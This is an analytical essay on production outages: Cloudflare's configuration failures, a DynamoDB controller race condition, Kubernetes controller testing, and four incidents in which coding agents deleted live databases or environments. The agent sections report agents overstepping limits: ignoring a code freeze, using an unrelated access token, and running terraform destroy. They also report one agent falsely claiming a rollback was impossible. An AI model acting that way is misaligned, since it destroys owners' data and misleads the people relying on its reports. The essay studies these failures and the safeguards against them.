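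The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Three quarters of the blocks survived because the task worked through the list gradually, but nothing checked the network's health along the way. Tuber and Trumic give the duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, although their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, an hour less. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. A company that replaces many risky procedures at once makes a lot of changes before the new protections are ready, though this doesn't mean that Cloudflare should have kept the manual process.

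Cloudflare declared the programme complete on 1 May 2026, a month after its target. A new tool called Snapstone bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. Teams can add other types of configuration to Snapstone when they recognise a danger, so it may not cover changes that look harmless, as turning off the test tool did in December.

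Cloudflare also changed its servers to keep the last good configuration, where possible, when they can't read a new one. This would have helped in November, when the software couldn't handle the file, but not in July, when the configuration was readable but wrong. AI reviewers now check code against written engineering rules and require an extra manual review if it departs from them. Cloudflare thinks these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both winter outages. It also created backup ways for engineers to get into 18 important services in an emergency, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April.

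There is some evidence that all this has helped. Cloudflare's list of outage posts includes several outages of its own services between June 2025 and February 2026, but none since then that Cloudflare caused. However, the list includes only outages Cloudflare chose to write about, and a period without them doesn't rule out dormant mistakes like the one from June 2025.

Preventing the July outage would have required a different protection, an automatic stop when a change withdraws too many addresses too quickly. Cloudflare planned this after February. When it announced the end of the programme, Cloudflare claimed the work would have prevented the November and December outages. It didn't claim this about July, and didn't say whether the automatic stop is working or whether the company has retired the old address system.

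## Amazon DynamoDB, 2025: automated controllers that undid each other's work

Three months after Cloudflare's July outage, in which two changes made by people combined, AWS had an outage in which the conflicting changes came from two copies of the same program. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, both copies were updating the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Between them they removed every address for the service there, and customers couldn't open new connections to it for more than two and a half hours. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so the disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

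Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave a more detailed account at AWS's re:Invent conference later that year. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### The Planner, the Enactors and the clean-up

In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over the servers behind them. DNS has to direct each customer to one of these load balancers, and the right list keeps changing as AWS adds capacity or hardware fails. AWS automated the updates with two components:

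- The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan, which lists them and gives each a share of the traffic.
- The Enactor takes the latest plan and puts it into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors in separate Availability Zones (isolated parts of a region), so that one can carry on if another fails.

Each plan is a desired state, and the Enactors are controllers that all do the same work. A plan covers several endpoints, the names that customers connect to. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one at a time.

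According to Howard, every plan gets a complete new set of DNS records, and the Enactor then points the public name at the new set. This makes it easy to go back to the old set, which is still there. But the old records pile up, and the team worried about running out of records. So when an Enactor finishes a plan, it runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

### How plan 100 replaced plan 110

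As an example with invented numbers, suppose plan 99 is live, Enactor A picks up plan 100, and the clean-up deletes any plan more than five versions older than the one just applied.

| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B | Live plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that 100 is newer than 99 | Is idle | 99 |
| 2 | Gets stuck at other endpoints while the Planner writes plans 101 to 110 | Is idle | 99 |
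| 3 | Is still stuck | Checks that 110 is newer than 99 and applies it to every endpoint | 110 |
| 4 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies 100 | Starts the clean-up | 100 |
| 5 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 because it is too old | None |

Enactor A's check was correct in step 1. It became stale in step 3, when plan 110 went live at the main endpoint, because plan 100 was then older than the live plan. Enactor A didn't check again before writing.

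Overwriting a newer plan with an older one wasn't enough to cause an outage. If Enactor A had been holding plan 106, the clean-up would not have deleted it, and the next plan would soon have replaced it. Howard said the team had considered that case and found it acceptable, but had never imagined an Enactor falling so far behind. The clean-up also relied on the assumption that a very old plan couldn't be live, which was no longer true. Checking whether the plan was live just before deleting it would have saved plan 100, provided nothing could change between the check and the deletion.

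After the deletion at 11:48 PM, DNS queries for the main endpoint returned no addresses. They didn't return an error, because an empty answer is a valid DNS response.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a small model. TLA+ is a language for describing a system precisely enough that software can search through its possible states. The search found a sequence of steps that deleted the live plan when the model split an Enactor's work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The fault couldn't occur when the model represented that work as a single uninterrupted action.

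The post attributes the split to performance, because long uninterrupted operations would block other work. Howard instead said that the team doesn't much care how fast the Enactors work as a group, since one of them is enough. Each endpoint has its own lock, which only one Enactor can hold at a time, and he said the team decided against a single lock for all endpoints because it would have complicated the system. Howard works on the system, while the model is based on public descriptions, so his explanation is probably better.

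### Why the next plan didn't repair it

The Planner was still writing plans, so plan 111 should have restored the addresses. AWS's summary says only that the deletion left an "inconsistent state" in which no Enactor could apply a plan. Howard explained that whenever an Enactor switches to a new plan, it also updates a rollback record to point to the plan that was live before. It makes both changes in one transaction, so if either fails, neither takes effect. After the deletion, there was no previous plan for the rollback record to point to. The code couldn't handle that, so every attempt to apply a new plan failed and people had to step in.

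He also explained the "unusually high delays" mentioned in the summary. An Enactor that fails to get a lock waits and tries again. Normally all three Enactors fail about equally often, but that night one failed several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait.

After the outage, the team built a formal model of the system and found that the original design was correct, but the code had diverged from it over time "in little details". A proof of the original design would therefore not have caught the fault, which came in later through small changes. This resembles configuration drift, except that the changes were in the program that manages the configuration.

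A post on the Surfing Complexity blog, *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), lists five mechanisms that contributed to the incident, although all were meant to improve reliability: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. The post describes each as a good design decision.

### Restoring the addresses

Engineers identified the DNS records as the source at 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the deletion. The responsible team had received hundreds of alarms and needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The records had long random identifiers as names, which are harder for tired people to work with than for programs. Many of the repair tools also needed a working Enactor. Rogers' engineers had a similar problem because they could reach the failed routers only through the failed network.

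The addresses were back at 2:25 AM. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 because DNS servers had stored the empty answer.

By 5:38 AM, AWS had turned off the Planner and Enactors in every region, since the same failure could have happened in any of them. DNS keeps using the last plan when the automation stops, so this was safe for a while, although AWS couldn't add capacity automatically. Howard said the team had fixed the fault by 22 October and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October.

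### Health checks that removed working capacity

Restoring DynamoDB set off a second failure. EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, has management programs that hold a temporary claim on each physical machine and renew it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so the claims slowly expired during the outage. At 2:25 AM the programs began to re-establish them all, but there were so many that claims timed out before the work was finished and went back into the queue.

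AWS had no procedure for this. At 4:14 AM, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, and by 5:28 AM all the claims were back. But a backlog of network settings had built up, so new servers started without working connections.

This caused false failures in the health checks of AWS's Network Load Balancer, a product that customers use to spread traffic over their own servers. A health check tests whether a component responds, and the system removes from DNS any component that fails. The system was now putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed although the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. When the next check succeeded, the system put the components back, and the cycle could begin again.

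The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered automatic failover, which takes the load balancer's capacity in a whole Availability Zone out of service. Suppose an application needs 100 servers and has 50 in each of three zones. It can lose one zone and still have enough. If failover removes a second zone, 50 servers have to handle the work of 100, even though all 150 are healthy.

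Customers had connection errors from 5:30 AM. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back. They turned it on again at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered. Failed health checks had also shut down some of the servers that run Lambda, AWS's service for small programs, while EC2 was having trouble starting replacements.

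### What AWS promised to change

AWS announced these remedies:

- For DynamoDB, it would fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on.
- For the load balancers, it would limit how much capacity a single one can remove when failed health checks trigger failover.
- For EC2, it would regularly test how the management programs recover, and would slow down incoming work when the queue of network updates gets long.

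The limit on the load balancers is the most general of these. In the example above, a limit of one zone would have kept 100 servers in use, whatever had gone wrong with the checks. Google chose a similar limit after its 2019 outage. The drawback is that two zones do occasionally fail together, and the load balancers then keep sending customers to broken servers. That still seems better than removing both zones, which would overload the third.

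The limit also has to count removals made by people. AWS's *Zonal shift for your Network Load Balancer* describes how a customer can move traffic out of one zone by hand. It tells customers to check the remaining capacity first, because AWS may already have removed addresses from DNS. A limit that counted only automatic removals could let the customer and AWS each remove a different zone.

### Controllers with one goal and controllers with several

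The three Enactors had the same purpose, so a simple rule could resolve any conflict between them. The newer plan should take priority, but the software didn't enforce this at the right moment.

That rule doesn't work for controllers with different goals. Removing a server that fails its tests protects customers from errors, while keeping it protects the application from overload, and knowing which instruction is newer doesn't tell you which matters more. In October, the failover system was removing servers that failed their tests, and nothing stopped it when the removals put the application at risk of overload.

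Such controllers can interfere with each other without changing the same setting. *Kivi* (2023), which presents a verification tool for Kubernetes, describes a case with three controllers. One keeps the right number of pods running (a pod is usually one copy of a program). The scheduler assigns each pod to a machine, and the descheduler evicts pods that its rules classify as badly placed. The descheduler evicted some pods, the first controller replaced them, the scheduler placed the replacements, and the descheduler evicted those too, in an endless loop. *Kivi* adds that several teams may configure these controllers with different aims, so perhaps nobody has looked at all the rules together.

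### An autoscaler and a file in Git

Two controllers that do set the same value are easier to understand. Suppose a web shop's configuration file in Git specifies three copies of its program, and a GitOps controller restores that number every three minutes. An autoscaler also adjusts the number of copies to match the load every 15 seconds. Each copy can handle 100 requests a second, and 800 arrive each second during a sale.

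The autoscaler raises the number of copies to eight. At its next run, the GitOps controller finds eight instead of three, treats this as drift and stops five. Within 15 seconds the autoscaler sets the number back to eight, but new copies take a minute to start. So for 60 to 75 seconds in every three minutes, the shop can't handle 500 of the 800 requests arriving each second. Neither controller reports a fault, because all of its own actions succeed.

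The obvious fix is to take the number out of the file, or to tell the GitOps controller to ignore it. Then only the autoscaler controls the number. The file no longer shows how many copies should run, and the GitOps controller no longer corrects a wrong number, as with the settings that Terraform ignores. Setting a maximum in the autoscaler reduces that risk.

Repeated corrections are also a useful warning sign. *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (2025) describes a system in which users create agents that each specify the resources part of a cluster may use. A watcher reapplies the specification whenever the cluster deviates from it. If the watcher does this repeatedly, it marks the agent as conflicting and records how long the conflict lasts. Counting corrections this way would catch the GitOps controller within a few cycles. It wouldn't have helped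 with DynamoDB, because a single collision caused all the damage.

### Searching for faults in controllers

Researchers have found many faults of this kind in Kubernetes controllers by deliberately disrupting them. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool called Sieve, which first records how a controller behaves during a normal test. It then repeats the test, but crashes the controller halfway through a task, gives it outdated information about the cluster, or keeps some events from reaching it. If the cluster changes differently than it did in the normal run, there is probably a bug.

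In one test, a user deleted a MongoDB database and created a new one with the same name. Sieve then connected the controller to a server whose outdated data still showed the old database as marked for deletion. Because the controller identified databases by name instead of by their unique identifiers, it deleted the new database and its storage. As at DynamoDB, the controller acted on information that was no longer correct.

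Another case resembles the Enactors' failure to recover. A controller for RabbitMQ, a messaging system, had to enlarge a disk from 10 to 15 gigabytes. It recorded the new size as the current one before requesting the extra space. When Sieve crashed it between these two steps, the restarted controller read 15 gigabytes as the current size and never made the request.

Sieve found 46 bugs in ten popular controllers. Developers confirmed 35 of them and had fixed 22 when the paper appeared. A team that looked only for crashes and error messages would have found just five of the 46. Testing one controller took less than seven hours on 11 machines, so a nightly check is practical.

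*Acto* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for testing Kubernetes operators, which are controllers that each run one particular application. The tool automatically generates requests that a user might make of an operator and checks whether the system reaches the right state. It found 56 new bugs in eleven operators, and developers confirmed 42 of them.

Most of these bugs don't involve another controller. Gu (2026) examined 412 real failures in 13 operators and attributed only 5% of them, or about 20, to interactions with other operators in the same cluster. The rest came from problems with the managed application (42%), the cloud platform (30%) and the user interface (23%). The 5% may be too low, because a conflict between two operators that each work as designed isn't clearly a bug in either, and users may not report it. Still, the breakdown suggests that a company should first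 make sure each controller works properly on its own.

### Proving that a controller will finish

Testing can only find faults in the situations it tries. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, instead wrote three Kubernetes controllers together with mathematical proofs that they work. The property they proved is

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

Here *d* is a description of the desired state, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". If the owners stop changing *d*, the cluster will eventually match it and stay that way. The formula sets no time limit, so a controller that takes a week would satisfy it, but one that gets permanently stuck, as the Enactors did, would not. In 16 controllers, earlier testing tools had found 70 bugs that left the cluster permanently short of its desired state. These made up 69% of all the bugs the tools detected, and a controller with this proof can't have any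 of them.

Anvil's proof assumes that crashes and network faults eventually stop, though they may happen any number of times before then. It also assumes that built-in controllers competing with the verified one eventually pause. Kubernetes gives each object a version number and accepts a change only if the controller has seen the latest version. If a built-in controller keeps updating the same object, the verified controller's changes may be rejected every time, and it may never finish. In the web shop, proving the property for the GitOps controller would require assuming that the autoscaler eventually stops making changes, which isn't true during a sale.

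Proofs also take a lot of work. The three controllers needed between 4.5 and 7.4 lines of proof for each line of code. The effort did uncover serious bugs in the team's early versions and in the existing controllers it used for reference.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | DynamoDB's Enactors | Autoscaler and Git file | Load-balancer failover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner for each setting | Prevents the collision | Prevents the conflict | Doesn't help | The owner may fail with no substitute |
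| Rejecting outdated writes | Prevents the collision | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | A slow program may keep losing |
| Rate limits | Make the collision less likely | Slow the cycle down | Keep enough capacity in use | Urgent changes may take longer |
| Priorities | Don't help by themselves | Work if the autoscaler wins | Work if capacity comes first | Someone has to rank the goals in advance |
| Formal verification | Finds the fault if the model matches the code | Finds the conflict if the model includes both programs | Needs a model of all the systems involved | Thousands of lines of proof |

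A single writer is the simplest remedy where it is possible. AWS could have run just one Enactor, but it wanted the system to survive the loss of an Availability Zone. A company with the same requirement needs several writers and a way to order their changes.

DynamoDB's Enactors used locks that prevented two of them from writing to one endpoint at the same moment, but the locks didn't prevent an Enactor from waiting its turn and then writing an outdated plan. Each Enactor kept its lock as a DNS text record and confirmed, in the same transaction as its update, that it still held the lock. It could have confirmed the live plan's number in the same way. Enactor A would then have found 110 instead of 99, and the transaction would have failed.

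Changes like this can be hard to introduce into existing software. *Garen* (2026) presents a system for making a controller's updates take effect together or not at all, and analyses 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers. Many of the bugs remain unresolved, and developers often reject proposed fixes because they would reduce performance or break compatibility with older versions.

Howard left open whether routine changes should be rate-limited and given lower priority than urgent ones. Most of DynamoDB's new plans added capacity or shifted traffic, and could have waited for hours. With fewer plans, he said, the fault would never have come to light. Processing routine changes slowly and emergency changes quickly would therefore reduce the risk. But a team would rarely use a separate emergency process, so it may not know whether that process still works. Sending every change through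 one system tests that system every day, which is a good reason to keep it.

### When the writer is slow

An operations agent that changes a shared setting has the same problem as Enactor A, because it reads the system, works out what to do, and writes its change later. Suppose other programs change the setting at random times, once every ten minutes on average. A controller that writes one second after reading has about a 0.17% chance of acting on outdated information. For an agent that takes three minutes, the chance is 1 − *e*^(−0.3), or about 26%.

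Rejecting outdated writes protects the setting, but after a rejection the agent has to read everything again and reconsider, which may take another three minutes. At these rates, about three in four attempts would still succeed. If the setting changed every 30 seconds, only about one in 400 would, and the agent would do better to take a lock before it starts reading. While it holds the lock, every other program has to wait, including one that may be trying to fix an emergency.

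## Language-model agents that damaged production systems, 2025 and 2026

At DynamoDB, a program deleted a live plan that it had wrongly treated as unused. Language-model agents have made similar mistakes with other companies' data. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted a live database or a whole running environment in four widely reported incidents. In three of these, the owners feared they had lost their data for good, but all three later recovered it.

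All four agents were coding tools. They could damage production systems because somebody had given them access or left a password where they could find it.

### Replit and SaaStr's database, July 2025

Replit is a platform where users describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with it. SaaStr reports that the agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

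Replit used the same database for development and for the live app, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so any experiment the agent ran during development could change live records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

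The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier version) was impossible. He recovered the data himself, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent couldn't read that documentation until Replit gave it access on 1 August (Replit, 2025).

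Replit also separated the two databases. According to Replit, the database address in the agent's sessions now leads to the development copy, and the agent sees live data only through a read-only copy. This protects live data much better than the freeze did, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

Some Replit users dislike having separate development and production databases. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. Another suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would restore the arrangement Lemkin had. This is the kind of small, convenient change that people make and forget, though a few forum posts don't show how common it is.

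### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The second incident happened inside Amazon, and there are two accounts of it. The Financial Times published the first in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but nobody did.

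Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and saying any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, 2026).

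The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

The two accounts of Kiro mainly disagree about whether the cause was the agent's action or its excessive permissions. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also describe excessive permissions. Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, and right to fix them. But an engineer with the same permissions might never have deleted the environment, so the permissions don't explain why Kiro did.

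Neither account makes clear what the engineers had asked Kiro to do. Deleting and recreating something is often a reasonable way to fix it, as with a server that has drifted. Kiro may have applied a method that works well in a test environment to a system that customers were using.

After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A second reviewer is also a sensible protection against human mistakes, so The Decoder's criticism that the new safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's claim of user error seems too harsh. Amazon's target for Kiro use may be more relevant. According to Engadget, its leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week. As more engineers use an agent, it will more often run under an account with permissions that nobody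 has checked.

### Amazon's later measures

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months. The Financial Times, which had seen both versions, reported that somebody removed the phrase before the meeting.

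Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This resembles configuration drift, except that the documentation was out of date rather than the configuration files. An experienced engineer might have known the page was old, but an agent that searches hundreds of pages and returns a confident answer can hide the page's age from the person who acts on it.

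News reports disagree about what Amazon changed:

- The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder.
- Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of the most important systems. NDTV says it requires two reviews and written documentation before a change goes live.
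- CNBC reported a note from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, which promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.
- Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It also says that the Financial Times has corrected parts of its first report.

The first report directly contradicts Amazon's denial, but the second may not. Amazon may require two reviews for every change to the 335 systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Engineers who use AI would then face more review even though no rule mentions AI. This is a guess, but it would fit both the leaked documents and the denial. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to decide how much help from a tool makes a change "AI-assisted".

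### DataTalks.Club and the missing state file, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev blames himself for the best-documented incident. He runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering, and used Terraform to manage the site where students submit their homework. On 26 February he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes what happened over the next hour or so.

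Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate. He added it to the existing Terraform setup anyway, because sharing a network would save $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the course site and planned to build everything again. Grigorev had let the agent run the plan and apply steps. He stopped it when he noticed a long list of new resources, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

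Grigorev told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he didn't notice. It then said it would switch to `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue.

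The command deletes everything listed in the state file, so its meaning had changed:

| Moment | Resources in the state file | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| New computer, before the first apply | None | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped the apply | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent restored the old file | The live course site | The live course site |

Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the site. Again, two reasonable steps had combined to cause harm. Restoring the old state file was the right fix for the missing one, and `terraform destroy` was a reasonable way to remove the duplicates as long as the newer file was in place. Grigorev judged the `terraform destroy` step without knowing that the old file had been restored.

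The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) calls the root cause, started the trouble but by itself produced only some duplicate resources. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and asks for confirmation, and that list would have shown the live database. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. AWS's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his console and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had paid for a faster level of support, which raised his AWS bill by about 10%.

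He has since moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one computer. This prevents the mistake that created the duplicates, but it doesn't make `terraform destroy` any safer, because the shared file always lists the live site. To guard against deletion, he turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and stores backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands.

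### PocketOS and its host Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. When the agent found a credential that didn't match, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, to try to fix the problem.

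The agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created this token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database and its backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

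Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. He published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway did recover it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation of 27 April. In Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway also says the customer has all its data back, and gives a different picture of some of the faults:

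- Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.
- Crane writes that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that the request also deleted the backups, which made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite for disasters.
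- Both agree that the request took effect at once. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

Each is partly right about tokens. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database, if Crane had known to choose one. But he needed to manage domains for live services. The account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of the account they cover, not in which actions they allow, so a token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion of its data.

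The most instructive fault is the missing 48-hour delay. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard, but not those made through its programming interface, which scripts and agents use. That was reasonable when most requests came from tested scripts. Railway has now added the same delay to the programming interface, and also delays the deletion of backups. The 48-hour delay gives people time to notice a wrong deletion, though it doesn't prevent one.

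### The explanations that agents wrote afterward

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony. Replit's agent similarly called its deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had panicked.

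These texts are weak evidence of why the agents acted. When a user asks a language model for its reasons, the model generates an answer that fits the conversation so far. That conversation contains the commands it ran, the rules in its instructions and a question from a plainly upset user. The model can use the commands to describe its actions correctly, but it may have no record of what led to them, and it can write a plausible explanation either way. Most readers would expect that explanation to list the rules it broke.

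The Replit case shows how unreliable such statements can be, because the same agent falsely said that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr describes this as a lie and an attempt at concealment, but the evidence shows only that the statement was false. It could just as well have come from a model that had never seen Replit's documentation and guessed. SaaStr says the statement nearly kept them from recovering the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

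Some parts of a confession can be useful because people can check them. PocketOS can check the log to see whether anyone requested a deletion. A better way to learn why the agent chose to delete the volume would be to repeat the task many times in a harmless copy of the system, with and without particular instructions, and count how often the agent deletes it.

### The agents' errors and the conditions they found

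Each incident needed both a bad decision by an agent and a system that let the decision do serious damage:

| Incident | Agent's error | Condition it found | A barrier that would have helped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | One database for development and live use | Separate databases | Lemkin rolled the data back |
| Kiro | Reportedly deleted a live environment to fix it | Broad permissions and no second approval | Narrower permissions | Service returned after a reported 13 hours |
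| DataTalks.Club | Swapped the state file and deleted everything in it | Two sites in one setup, no deletion protection | Deletion protection | AWS restored a hidden copy after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | Used an unrelated token to delete a volume | A token with too much power, immediate deletion | A 48-hour delay | Railway recovered the data within about three days |

Most of these conditions were latent misconfigurations. The domain token had always had permission to delete the database, but this caused no harm while people used it only for domains.

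This supports Amazon's argument that a person could have done the same damage. But an agent can make a latent fault much more likely to cause damage. Crane knew what his token was for, so he had no reason to try it on a storage volume. The agent was looking for any token that would let it finish, and it tried the one it found. A company can no longer assume that an excessive permission is fairly safe just because its staff have never thought of using it.

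Written instructions didn't help much in the two cases where we know the agent had them. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane says that his project's rules and Cursor's own rules both forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. We can't tell from these cases how often such rules work, because cases where agents follow them don't get reported. The barriers in the table work whether or not the agent follows instructions, and they would all protect against a tired engineer's mistakes too.

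In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent correctly advised against combining the two sites, but Grigorev overruled it to save a few dollars. A fair account of what agents do to infrastructure would include good advice like this, which people rarely report unless something goes wrong afterward.

### Why these incidents became public

The three small incidents became known because Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane wrote about them. All three run businesses and were free to publish, which employees of large companies usually aren't. The Kiro incident came out two months later, through people who spoke to a newspaper, although Amazon says no customer had asked about it. Other companies have probably had similar incidents that nobody leaked.

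The first reports also tend to describe the damage at its worst, so adding up the losses from them will overestimate the total. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover several months of data, which was true when Crane wrote his post but not a few days later. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), the entry for DataTalks.Club in a public list of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that reports Grigorev's data loss but omits the recovery. The AI Incident Database, a similar list, does mention the recovery at PocketOS.

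Companies have an incentive not to classify incidents as AI failures. If an agent causes an incident using an engineer's overly broad permissions, the company can file it under access controls, and it won't appear in a count of AI incidents. Amazon has said that it sees no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. When The Register asked, the company stood by this claim but provided no data that outsiders could check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

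*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count shows that the problem isn't limited to a few careless founders, but it doesn't measure how risky agents are. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million agent sessions, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. The FCA could give a failure rate for technology changes because it had also counted the successful ones. Comparing agents with people would require counting both successes and failures for each group on similar tasks.

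The four incidents are poor evidence about configuration drift because most were single destructive acts. The DataTalks.Club incident comes closest to drift. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes it as "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions", but the chain took about an hour, and Grigorev made several of the decisions himself.

Small changes by agents that slowly add up to a problem would seldom make the news, even if this were common. A deleted database harms identifiable people at a known time, and someone often has a screenshot. But if an agent clears an error by granting too much access, as the engineer with the monthly sales report did, everyone involved is satisfied. The agent could do this every week for a year without causing an outage. Agents also haven't had access to production systems for long, so some of the harm may not have appeared yet.

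If a thief later uses one of those permissions, the news will be about a theft, and investigators may not learn that an agent granted the permission. The Financial Times reported that agents at AWS worked with their engineers' permissions. If an agent also uses the engineer's account, the audit log will show the engineer's name.

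## Operations agents in benchmarks and in supervised use

Besides general coding tools, companies build agents specifically for site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping live services running. Researchers break systems on purpose to test these agents, so the evidence includes successes as well as failures.

### How an agent handles an incident

An agent typically works through an incident in six steps:

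1. An alert reports a symptom, such as failing customer requests.
2. The agent reads logs, settings and traces (records of a request's path through the system) without changing anything.
3. It names the faulty component and the cause.
4. It proposes a change.
5. It carries out the change, after a person's approval if the company requires that.
6. It checks whether the service has recovered, and goes back to step 2 if not.

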